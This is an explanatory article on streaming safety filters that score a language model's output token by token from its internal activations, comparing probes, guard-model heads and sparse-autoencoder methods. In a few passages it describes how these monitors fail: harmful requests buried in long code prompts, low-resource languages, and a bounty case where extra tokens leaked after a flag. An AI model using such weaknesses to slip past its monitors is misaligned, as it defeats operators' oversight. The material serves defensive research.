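# Filtering unsafe output token by token from a language model's internal features, and how reliably it works across languages and domains

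## How a filter can read a model while it writes

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that run these models usually use safety filters that check the text for content such as weapons instructions or encouragement of self-harm and block what they catch. Older filters check the finished text, while newer ones run as the text is being written. At each token, a newer filter computes a harm score from numbers that a model has just produced, and it can stop the response before the rest appears.

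### One token at a time

The text a user submits is the prompt. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) represents the model's response as a sequence of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. At step i, the model picks tᵢ based on the prompt and every token it has already produced, t₁ to tᵢ₋₁. It then adds tᵢ to the text and runs again to pick the next token.

In each run, every token starts as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a new list for the token, several thousand numbers long, and mixes in information from the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called its activations, or hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. Because the layers mix in earlier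 tokens, the activations at the 200th token also contain a lot of information about the meaning of the first 199, which makes them worth checking for signs of harm.

A filter's score trails the text by one token, because the model outputs a token at the end of one run and only passes it through its layers on the next run, which also produces the following token. *PGuard* (2026), a filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses that single run to score the text up to and including token t while the model predicts token t + 1. An operator who wants to keep the offending token off the screen therefore has to delay the display by at least one token.

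### Why a check at the end comes too late

Chatbots show text as they produce it, and users expect them to. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who built safeguards for the AI company Anthropic, write in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a practical filter has to preserve, among other things, a quick first token and a continuous display.

A response-level filter judges only the complete response, so it works poorly with streaming, where users see text as the model writes it. Li and colleagues describe two options for a service that uses one. It can show the text immediately and withdraw it if the filter flags it, but by then the user has read it. Or it can hold the text back until the check is finished, which makes every user wait, including the great majority who asked for nothing harmful.

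Even a short delay in stopping the output can matter. Sharma and colleagues offered outside testers up to $15,000 to get answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past their filter. In one case the filter worked, but a fault in the software around it let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after it flagged the text. The resulting report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on nearly every forbidden question in a field.

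A streaming filter judges the response while the model is still writing. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a scale with filters that run after every token at one end and filters that run once, after the full response, at the other. A filter can also run at intervals in between, such as at the end of each sentence. A filter that runs earlier has less text to judge. A response that opens "The quickest way into a locked house is" may go on "to call a locksmith", but a token-by-token filter has to score the opening without the ending. *FreoStream* (2026) links these missing future tokens to two kinds of error in streaming filters, which block harmless text on sensitive subjects and miss some jailbreaks.

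### Whose activations

The filter can get its numbers from two places. One is a guard model, a separate language model trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. An early example is Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). It takes a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and writes "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it then lists the categories that the text violates. The filter can use the probability of that first word as a score.

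A full-text guard model can check a response in progress only by rereading it. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team tried this with their own guard model, resubmitting the whole response so far after every 32 new tokens. For a 1,024-token response, the guard reads 16,896 tokens over 32 checks, more than sixteen times the length of the response. Li and colleagues add that a model trained on complete texts works best on nearly complete ones, so it tends to stop harmful responses late. A guard model built for streaming, such as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, avoids the rereading by using its own activations to score each token as it arrives. The operator still has to run it as a second model alongside the one writing the response.

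The other place is the model that is doing the writing. Its activations exist already, so the only extra work is to read them, usually with a probe. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the activations h by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights and σ is the S-shaped function that does the squeezing. Other filters first use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into recognisable concepts, then score those concepts.

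*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe covering every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Putting one token through a small separate model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes about 8 billion operations, some 20,000 times as many. The overhead in practice is higher than the operation count suggests, because a badly placed probe can make the processors wait for one another. Even so, the PGuard team measured only 0.82% to 2.26% of added time on a model with 122 billion parameters. The separate classifiers of Sharma and colleagues, one for prompts and one for responses, added 23.7% to the computation needed to run their model.

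The PGuard team calls filters that read a model's internal activations "native" and separate guard models "external". An external filter can be used with any model, whereas a native filter needs access to the model's internals and works with only one model, because a probe's weights are meaningless on another model's activations.

The parts of such a filter existed before they were combined. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) used probes to measure how well each layer of an image classifier separated the classes. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers and made sure that measuring never influenced the network. Guard models that judged finished text, such as Llama Guard, appeared in 2023. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues described a classifier that scored a response at every token and stopped it if the score passed a threshold.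 Li and colleagues' monitor and Qwen3Guard followed that year. By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had run a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations across a month of real traffic, recording what it would have blocked.

### Counting hits and false alarms

The filter acts when a score is above a set value, called the threshold. In a hypothetical example, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 checks 1,000 responses, 100 of which are harmful.

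| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless responses | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful responses that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 20%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 out of 125, or 0.64. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that the filter flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

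Most comparisons between filters use F1. On eight public collections of responses, the PGuard team reports an average F1 of 0.860 for its best native version, 0.830 for the streaming Qwen3Guard and 0.881 for the best guard model in the test. The team ran the comparison itself and tuned the thresholds for its own filter, while most rivals ran on default settings, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is weak evidence that one filter is better. The Qwen team's figures suggest how much accuracy is lost by streaming. On English responses, its largest full-text model averages 0.839, and the streaming model of the same size averages 0.811.

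F1 can be misleading for a public service because it includes precision, which depends on how common harm is in the test. If the filter in the table kept the same recall and false positive rate but screened 10,000 responses of which only 10 were harmful, it would catch 8 of them and raise about 500 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 0.64 to under 0.02. Harmful text tends to make up a large share of test collections but very little of live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues therefore compared their probes and classifiers at thresholds that refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes for Google's Gemini models. They chose their threshold using a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

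AUROC (AUC in some papers) is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is a good measure of whether the activations hold the information but a poor guide to what a filter will do at a given setting. Suppose three harmful texts in English score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three harmless ones score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. If every score is half as large in another language, the harmful texts score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. They still score above all the harmless ones, so AUROC is still 1.0, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 catches none of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would separate the two groups again.

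Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found a milder case of this in three real models. They used prompts in ten widely written languages to derive a weighted sum of the activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it to 23 languages. AUROC was above 0.85 in most of them. But harmful prompts scored lower in the languages with the least text, and the threshold from the ten languages could fit them badly, especially in two of the three models. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language were often enough to find a better threshold.

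### Unfamiliar text, lookalikes and languages

A change of language is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data developers use to build a filter and the data it processes in use. A change in prompt length is another. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In testing, it missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks placed in prompts alongside whole code repositories. The probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a few harmful lines hardly change the average for a very long text.

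False positive rates depend just as much on the choice of harmless examples. Hard negatives resemble harmful requests, such as a request to explain how attackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Easy negatives look plainly different, like a routine programming question. The same linear probe raised false alarms on 11.41% of the hard negatives and 1.05% of ordinary traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to do the same job, also did worse on the hard negatives, with false alarm rates of 14.09% and 0.3%. A low false positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which negatives were used. Inan and colleagues warn that one of their own scoring methods can drop the hard negatives for a category and so make results look better than they are.

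Researchers usually classify languages by how much text is available in them. Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers commonly use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a proxy. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set the thresholds that Aziz and colleagues also use. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive (German, Chinese), mid-resource languages between 0.1% and 1% (Arabic, Korean), and low-resource languages less than 0.1% (Swahili, Yoruba). The tiers don't depend on how many people speak a language. Deng and colleagues put Bengali, which has 285 million native speakers, in the lowest tier.

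A language's tier can also differ between sources. The language table in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) puts Bengali in the middle tier, but the same appendix lists it as low-resource in the older test set from Deng and colleagues. A second scheme comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), which sorts languages into six classes, from 0 for those with almost no digital resources to 5 for those with the most. Researchers who use this scheme often group the classes into three tiers. *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, counts classes 0 to 2 as low, 3 as mid, and 4 and 5 as high. Two papers that each report an average for "low-resource languages" may therefore have averaged over quite different lists.

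## Scoring each token with a probe or a classification head

A probe computes a harm score for each token as a weighted sum of the activations at that token. Most streaming filters published since 2025 are variations on this method. Some use activations from more layers, and others replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. The headline numbers often overstate the gains from these changes.

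### The weighted sum

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a probe has the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the constant b = −1. A response begins "The quickest way into a locked house is to call a locksmith", and at the last token the activations are h = (0.2, 0.6, 0.4). The probe computes

w · h + b = 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 1 = −1

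The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns the sum, called the logit, into a score. A logit of −1 gives a score of 0.27, and a logit of 0 gives exactly 0.5. If the response had gone on to recommend a crowbar and the activations were (1.5, −0.4, 1.2), the logit would be 3 and the score 0.95.

Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged. The developer runs labelled conversations through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts only w and b until harmful text gets high scores. The labels usually cover whole responses, so the developer also needs a way to work out which tokens are harmful.

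The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ in January 2026 uses the same formula on a longer list. It joins the activations from all L layers end to end:

ψₜ = [hₜ⁽¹⁾; hₜ⁽²⁾; …; hₜ⁽ᴸ⁾], scoreₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

With two layers of three numbers each, ψ would have six numbers and the probe six weights. On a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, ψ has 188,416 numbers and the probe has the same number of weights.

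To see whether the extra layers help, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which outside testers had tried to extract information about weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks got past the all-layer probe. Every version with fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe almost matched a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat a classifier about a third of that size. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifiers tended to make different mistakes, which is why Anthropic's production system combines a probe with a classifier.

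### A guard model with two heads

A classification head does the same job as a probe but usually has several outputs. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model from October 2025, has two heads attached to its last layer, one for the user's prompt and one for the response. Each head predicts the severity and category of the harm.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a classification head that multiplies the last layer's activations at each response token by a learned weight matrix and normalizes the result. Two more matrices convert the normalized result into one logit per severity level and one per harm category. The severity levels are safe, controversial and unsafe, and the eight categories include violence, self-harm and copyright violation. The head that classifies prompts has a ninth category for jailbreak attempts.

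A function called softmax then converts each set of logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the severity logits are 2.0 for safe, 0.5 for controversial and −1.0 for unsafe, the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. With only two options, softmax gives the same probabilities as a sigmoid applied to the difference between the logits.

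The response head runs at every token. The prompt head has its own weights and its score counts only once, at the marker that ends the user's turn, when the guard has the whole prompt. (The printed formula for the response category uses the prompt head's weights, but the report lists a separate set, so this is probably a misprint.)

The Qwen team attributes the streaming version's lower accuracy to its having only part of the text, but this can't fully explain the gap. The prompt head has the whole prompt, yet the largest model's average F1 on English prompts still drops from 0.900 in the full-text version to 0.883 in the streaming one. The middle-sized model fits the explanation better, losing only 0.002 on prompts and 0.019 on responses. All of these averages are somewhat inflated, because for each test set the team counted "controversial" as safe or as unsafe, whichever gave the higher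 score.

### Heads on the writing model

A chatbot's model has one head on its last layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) adds a second head beside it to score the text so far. This head is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that computes several rounds of weighted sums with a non-linear step between them. An MLP can detect combinations that a single sum misses, such as two numbers that indicate harm only when both are high. Going from one round to five raised F1 by about 0.05 on both prompts and responses, and further rounds improved it little or not at all.

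The fairest comparison is with WildGuard, a full guard model trained on the same data. With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the base for both, ShieldHead averaged 0.793 on three sets of prompts and WildGuard averaged 0.771. On two sets of responses, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, ShieldHead averaged 0.843 and WildGuard 0.829. On these datasets, the small head did at least as well as retraining a whole model.

Those tests score whole texts. To check individual tokens, Xuan and colleagues had two people label 2,694 tokens from 30 conversations, and ShieldHead reached an F1 of 0.847. That is only modestly better than the 0.786 a filter would have scored by flagging every token. This baseline is high because the annotators marked everything after the first unsafe token in a text as unsafe, and so labeled 65% of the tokens unsafe.

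ShieldHead gives some reason to think that one token's activations hold enough information about the rest of the text. In one example, it marked the word "steal" as risky in a user's prompt but not in a response that said stealing was "not permissible". The word was the same in both places, so the difference must have come from the context. *Speculative Probing* (2026), however, argues that a probe on the last token is too limited in some cases, compared with a classifier that works on the whole sequence. Its own filter is for services that use a small draft component to guess several tokens ahead. The filter uses the earlier text with little extra computation by reusing results that this component has already stored.

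Other designs use only the writing model's activations but vary the head's inputs or outputs. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a head that merges activations from several layers and, at every token, scores seven kinds of harmful intent and an eighth class for safe requests. In *Stop Early, Spend Less* (June 2026), Shu, Li and Xue instead use a probe on a single layer in the middle of the model. They report that it reproduces most of a strong guard model's decisions and describe it as built for speed rather than accuracy. Agreement with a guard is a weaker standard than accuracy because copying the guard's mistakes also raises the probe's score.

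### Which layer to use

ShieldHead uses the last layer, while Shu and colleagues use a middle one. The best evidence on which is better comes from *LLM Safety From Within*, in which Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate linear probe on every layer of Qwen3-4B. Average F1 peaked at about 0.79 in the middle layers and was lower at the last. Their explanation is that early layers mostly process words and grammar, middle layers mostly process meaning, including ideas such as malicious intent, and the final layers shift back towards predicting the next token.

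Their own filter, SIREN, combines all the layers but keeps only the most useful numbers from each:

1. It averages each layer's activations over all the tokens in the text.
2. It trains a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
3. In each layer, it keeps the numbers with the largest weights until they make up a set share of the total, usually 60% to 90%. At 60%, the version for a small Llama model keeps 571 numbers out of 32,706.
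4. It multiplies the numbers from each layer by that layer's importance, (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min), where f is the F1 of the layer's probe on held-out data. If the best layer scores 0.80 and the worst 0.60, a layer with 0.70 gets an importance of 0.5.
5. It joins what is left into one list and passes it to an MLP, which produces the score.

SIREN on Qwen3-4B averaged 0.867 on seven test collections of prompts and responses, while the full-text Qwen3Guard of the same size averaged 0.834. SIREN had an advantage because Jiao and colleagues trained it on the training portions of the same seven collections but used Qwen3Guard as released. But SIREN also beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 by 0.11 on average on a set of reasoning traces from three models, which neither filter was trained on.

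The improvement from 0.79 for the best single layer to 0.867 for all layers probably comes partly from a more expressive classifier, not just from using more layers. The single-layer probes are linear, while the combined filter is an MLP, and Xuan and colleagues gained about 0.05 from a deeper head without using any other layer.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. Its six-layer MLP, trained on only the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, had an F1 score of 0.835 on AEGIS 2.0 and 0.827 on BeaverTails. SIREN scored 0.829 and 0.838 with the same model. The comparison is only rough, because the two teams prepared their data differently and may not have calculated F1 in the same way. Still, a large enough head on the last layer seems to make up much of the gap. Anthropic's results are better evidence for using many layers, because the probe stayed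 linear and only the layers changed.

SIREN can also run during generation, with no further training, by applying the same classifier at each token to the average of the activations so far. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retrained SIREN on Qwen3-8B, tested it on responses to WildGuard prompts, and found it less accurate when used this way. Its F1 was 0.789 when only the final score counted and 0.559 when a flag at any token counted. Counting a flag at any token can't miss a harmful response that the final score catches, so the whole drop must come from false alarms. A likely reason is that this version also averaged over the prompt. Early in a response, the average is mostly prompt, so a harmful request could trigger the filter even when the model is about to refuse.

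### Changing the layers during a response

Before each score, ADTGuard (October 2026) uses a small component called the router to choose four of the language model's layers, based on the prompt and the response so far. The router turns this context into a vector and compares it with a vector of the same length that it has learned for each layer. It picks the four layers whose vectors match the context best and uses softmax to weight them. The language model still runs all its layers, because it needs them to generate the next token.

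Two more components turn the four readings into a score. One works through the chosen layers from shallow to deep, and the other keeps a running summary across tokens so that evidence of harm can build up over a response.

Wei and colleagues compared ADTGuard with SIREN and Kelp, two other filters that use Qwen3-8B's activations. Kelp also keeps a running summary but uses one fixed layer. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Stream on each collection's training data. The scores below are F1, counting a response as flagged if the filter flags it at any checked point.

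| Test set | ADTGuard | Better of SIREN and Kelp | Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval prompts, new responses | 0.936 | 0.883 | 0.928 |
| WildGuard prompts, new responses | 0.859 | 0.601 | 0.808 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.868 | 0.833 | 0.863 |
| BeaverTails | 0.874 | 0.832 | 0.867 |
| WildGuard, original responses | 0.739 | 0.601 | 0.783 |

ADTGuard's margins over Kelp and Qwen3Guard-Stream are hard to interpret because ADTGuard received twenty times as many training updates. It was trained for five epochs with a batch size of 8, while the other two were trained for one epoch with a batch size of 32.

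The moving layers also contribute very little. On the S-Eval set, Wei and colleagues started from a plain token-by-token classifier of about the same size and added one component at a time. The router raised F1 from 0.8605 to 0.8609, and the components that combine the layers and keep the running summary raised it to 0.875. The largest gain, to 0.936, came from better training targets, which assign lower scores to the early, harmless tokens of a harmful response.

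Using several layers for each token helps more than switching layers from one token to the next. The full system scored 0.919 when the router was limited to one layer per token, 0.932 with two and 0.936 with four. Using more than four brought no improvement. The difference between two layers and four is a few responses in a test set of 1,000, from a single training run.

The router makes 73% of its choices from layers 20 to 22 of the model's 36, which fits the finding of Jiao and colleagues that the middle layers are the most useful. The chosen set often changes from one token to the next, but this was recorded during training, when random noise in the network also shifts the choices. A filter that always used layers 20 to 22 might do just as well, but the paper doesn't test this.

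### Parameters and time

| Filter | Trained parameters | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All-layer linear probe, Cunningham and colleagues | about 188,000 on a 46-layer model | not given |
| ShieldHead | about 1% of Llama Guard's | 0.4 ms per token |
| Last-layer MLP, Khatri and colleagues | 12.6 million | under 1 ms per check |
| SIREN on Qwen3-4B | 14 million | not given |
| ADTGuard | 15.6 million | 2.33 ms per token |
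| Qwen3Guard-Stream | a separate model of 0.6 to 8 billion | not given |

*PlugGuard* appears to be a later version of Kelp, because it has the same subtitle and test collection. It uses 20 million parameters and adds less than half a millisecond per token.

The teams used different hardware, so overhead is better compared as a share of generation time than in milliseconds. ShieldHead takes 0.4 ms, while the model takes 48 ms to produce a token, so the overhead is less than 1%. ADTGuard increased the total time by 12.4%, from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, on a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer. It also increased the wait for the first token from 104 to 127 ms.

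Khatri and colleagues say their probe adds effectively no delay because it can run while the model is working on the next token. This is true only if the software runs the two in parallel, which it did not do in the ADTGuard test.

### Why a new model needs a new probe

Each of a probe's weights applies to one position in a model's list of activations. In the example at the start of this section, the first weight is 2 because the first number in that model's activations tends to be high in harmful text. Another model may store the same information in a different position. Suppose a second model produced the same three numbers for the crowbar response in a different order, (−0.4, 1.2, 1.5). The old probe would compute −2.25 and give a score of 0.10 instead of 0.95. Real models differ by much more than the order of their numbers. They often have different numbers of layers and lists of different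 lengths, and the old weights can't be applied to a list of a different length.

Developers therefore train a new probe for every model. Jiao and colleagues did so for each of the four models they tested, and Wei and colleagues trained a separate detector for every combination of model and data set. A new version of the same product also gets a new probe. Anthropic's experiments used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a probe on Sonnet 4.5's own activations.

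Rebuilding a probe for a new model takes little computing time, because the developer can run the same labelled conversations through the new model and fit the weights again. Xuan and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B in less than an hour on four graphics processors, and SIREN took six processor-hours on Qwen3-4B. But the new probe may not perform as well as the old one. With the same recipe and training data, ShieldHead scored 0.885 on SafeRLHF when built on Gemma 2 9B and 0.767 on Llama-3.1-8B, so an operator who changes models has to test the filter again.

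*COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a separate filter for prompts, points out that probes can't protect a service built on closed models or on a mix of models from different suppliers. A probe also can't block a prompt before the model starts processing it.

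## Scoring each token with sparse autoencoder features

A linear probe on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model has about 4,000 weights. When it blocks a response, the high score is a sum of thousands of small terms, and no single term means much to the developer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the same activations as a far longer list in which almost every entry is zero and the few nonzero entries often match recognisable concepts. A filter can add up the entries for harmful concepts, and the developer can see which concepts triggered it.

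Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, built a streaming filter this way and reported a higher average F1 than fourteen other filters. Most of that lead comes from a single test set and from how they scored one family of the other filters. Other researchers have mostly found that SAE features are no better than plain probes for detection, though the features are easier to interpret.

### The encoder and the decoder

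An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activations h, a list of d numbers, into a list z of M numbers, where M is much larger than d. The decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = TopK(W_enc (h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b is a learned vector. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Some SAEs instead set only the negative entries to zero, so the number of active entries varies from token to token. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. So ĥ is b plus a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

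Training needs no labels. The developer runs text through the language model, collects the activations, and adjusts the SAE's weights to minimise the squared error between h and ĥ. Because only k features can be active at a time, the SAE must learn directions that can be combined a few at a time to approximate the activations of many different tokens.

For example, suppose h has two numbers, b is zero, k is 1, and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which the encoder also uses as its weights. For h = (1.2, 1.6), the feature values are 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0. TopK keeps only the third, and the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), so one active feature reproduces both numbers in h exactly.

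Real SAEs are much larger. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team released SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. On Qwen3-8B, each SAE turns 4,096 numbers into about 65,000 features and keeps 50 or 100 of them active. According to a common hypothesis, an SAE needs more features than the layer has numbers because the model represents more concepts in the layer than there are numbers, so the concepts overlap and each number contributes to many of them.

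To find out what a feature responds to, researchers collect the texts where it is most active and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, labels one feature in layer 18 of Qwen3-8B as "ancient peoples and places".

Some evidence suggests that detectors built on features are easier to inspect. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compares two linear probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, on Google's Gemma 2 models. The probe on SAE features was less accurate, but it had a few large weights and the rest near zero, while the probe on raw activations had thousands of small weights and no outliers.

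### How NExT-Guard computes a score

NExT-Guard reads the activations of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, the Qwen team's full-text guard model. Fang and colleagues argue that a guard model can only classify a full text correctly if it picks up evidence while processing it, so signs of harm should already be present at individual tokens. They use SAE features to find those signs, so they don't need tokens labelled by hand. The method has two stages, and the first four steps below happen only once.

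1. Collect safe and unsafe conversations from the training portions of existing safety data sets. Each needs only one label for the whole text.
2. Run them through the guard and the SAE to get a value for every feature at every token.
3. For each feature, keep only its highest value in each text. This is called max-pooling, and it suits harm that appears in a short phrase.
4. Compare the highest values in unsafe and safe texts, rank the features, and keep about 32.
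5. During generation, multiply each kept feature's value at the newest token by its weight and add up the results. If the sum passes the threshold, stop the response.

The ranking in step 4 uses the standardised mean difference:

s = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe)

Here μ is the average of a feature's highest values and σ is their standard deviation. Step 5 uses s as the feature's weight, so a feature gets a high weight if it is reliably stronger in unsafe texts and a lower one if its values vary widely.

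Suppose the filter keeps three features:

| Feature | Average highest value, unsafe | Average highest value, safe | Standard deviations, added | Weight s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in tools | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Avoiding detection | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Doors and locks | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The threshold is 3. A response begins "The quickest way into a locked house is to call a locksmith". At the last token, only "doors and locks" is active, with a value of 4, so the score is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the text continues. If the response recommends a crowbar instead, the features at that token might be 2.5, 0 and 3. The score is then

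1.3 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.85

and the filter stops the response. A developer who looks into the decision finds that 3.25 of the 3.85 came from "break-in tools". If that feature had varied more, with standard deviations adding up to 5.2, its weight would have been 0.5 and the score only 1.85.

Max-pooling tends to give longer texts higher values, so if the unsafe answers in the calibration data are longer than the safe ones, a feature could get a high weight partly because of their length.

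The formula is close to a linear probe. Each feature is a weighted sum of the activations until TopK sets most features to zero. Without TopK, the score would also be a weighted sum of activations, and NExT-Guard would be a linear probe with unusual weights. The SAE determines the directions and removes weak signals, so many faint signs of harm can't add up to a flag.

Fang and colleagues also tried a more complicated version. They picked the three features that best identify unsafe texts and labeled a token unsafe if the whole text was unsafe and at least one of those features was active on that token. They then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict these makeshift labels from 10,000 features. It averaged 0.904 on prompts and 0.820 on responses, slightly below the simple weighted sum.

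Scoring a token with SAE features takes more computation than using a linear probe, because the encoder must compute every feature before TopK can select the largest. With an SAE of the size used in Qwen-Scope, this takes about 540 million operations per token, compared with about 8,000 for a linear probe on the same layer. The SAE still needs only a small fraction of the computation of an 8-billion-parameter guard model. If the features come from a guard model, the operator has to run that model as well.

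### The reported lead over other filters

NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 0.908 on three sets of prompts and 0.843 on three sets of responses. The best rival streaming filters averaged 0.844 on the prompts and 0.770 on the responses.

The filter's lead on prompts depends on which mode of Qwen3Guard it is compared with. The strict mode counts "controversial" text as unsafe, and the loose mode counts it as safe. Fang and colleagues almost certainly ran the loose mode. For every Qwen3Guard model they tested, the Qwen3Guard scores they report on all three prompt sets are 0.005 to 0.015 below the loose-mode scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. On the Aegis prompts, they are 0.09 to 0.16 below the strict-mode scores.

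The table compares NExT-Guard with the 4-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard, first as Fang and colleagues measured it and then in strict mode. The last column gives the strict-mode score of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, whose internal features NExT-Guard uses.

| Test set | NExT-Guard | Streaming 4B, as Fang and colleagues report it | Streaming 4B, strict | Full-text 8B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, prompts | 0.889 | 0.743 | 0.859 | 0.914 |
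| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 0.840 | 0.791 | 0.866 | 0.861 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 0.995 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| **Average, prompts** | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.907 | 0.923 |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 0.888 | 0.637 | 0.676 | 0.705 |
| BeaverTails, responses | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.860 | 0.866 |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 0.829 | 0.827 | 0.831 | 0.861 |
| **Average, responses** | 0.843 | 0.770 | 0.789 | 0.811 |

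On prompts, the streaming guard in strict mode and NExT-Guard differ by only 0.001, far less than the margins of error of about 0.02 that Fang and colleagues give for most of their scores. They also write that NExT-Guard often beats the guard it was built from, but on prompts that guard's strict mode beats NExT-Guard.

Strict mode lowers the streaming guard's F1 on two other prompt collections, from 0.817 to 0.730 on ToxicChat and from 0.812 to 0.700 on OpenAI's moderation set, because the people who labelled those sets were more permissive. An operator has to choose one mode without knowing which labelling standard fits its traffic. But strict mode is the fairer comparison on the Aegis sets, because Fang and colleagues picked NExT-Guard's features using labels from existing safety data sets, which gave them a chance to match the strictness of those labels.

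NExT-Guard's lead on responses comes entirely from SafeRLHF, where it scores 0.25 higher than the streaming guard. It trails on BeaverTails and ties on Aegis 2.0. Without SafeRLHF, NExT-Guard would average about 0.82 and the streaming guard about 0.84, even by Fang and colleagues' reported figures.

NExT-Guard leads by 0.25 on SafeRLHF but not on the other data sets, which suggests that the gap comes more from differences in labels than from better detection of harm. If the calibration data included SafeRLHF's training portion, the chosen features would suit its labels, while the other guards used their own definitions of harm. Teams may also prepare SafeRLHF in different ways, which could explain why ShieldHead, with either of its base models, scored well above all fourteen of NExT-Guard's rivals on it.

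### A filter that flags everything

F1 can be high for a useless filter. A rule that flags every text has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of harmful texts, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). This is 0.667 if half the texts are harmful and 0.75 if 60% are.

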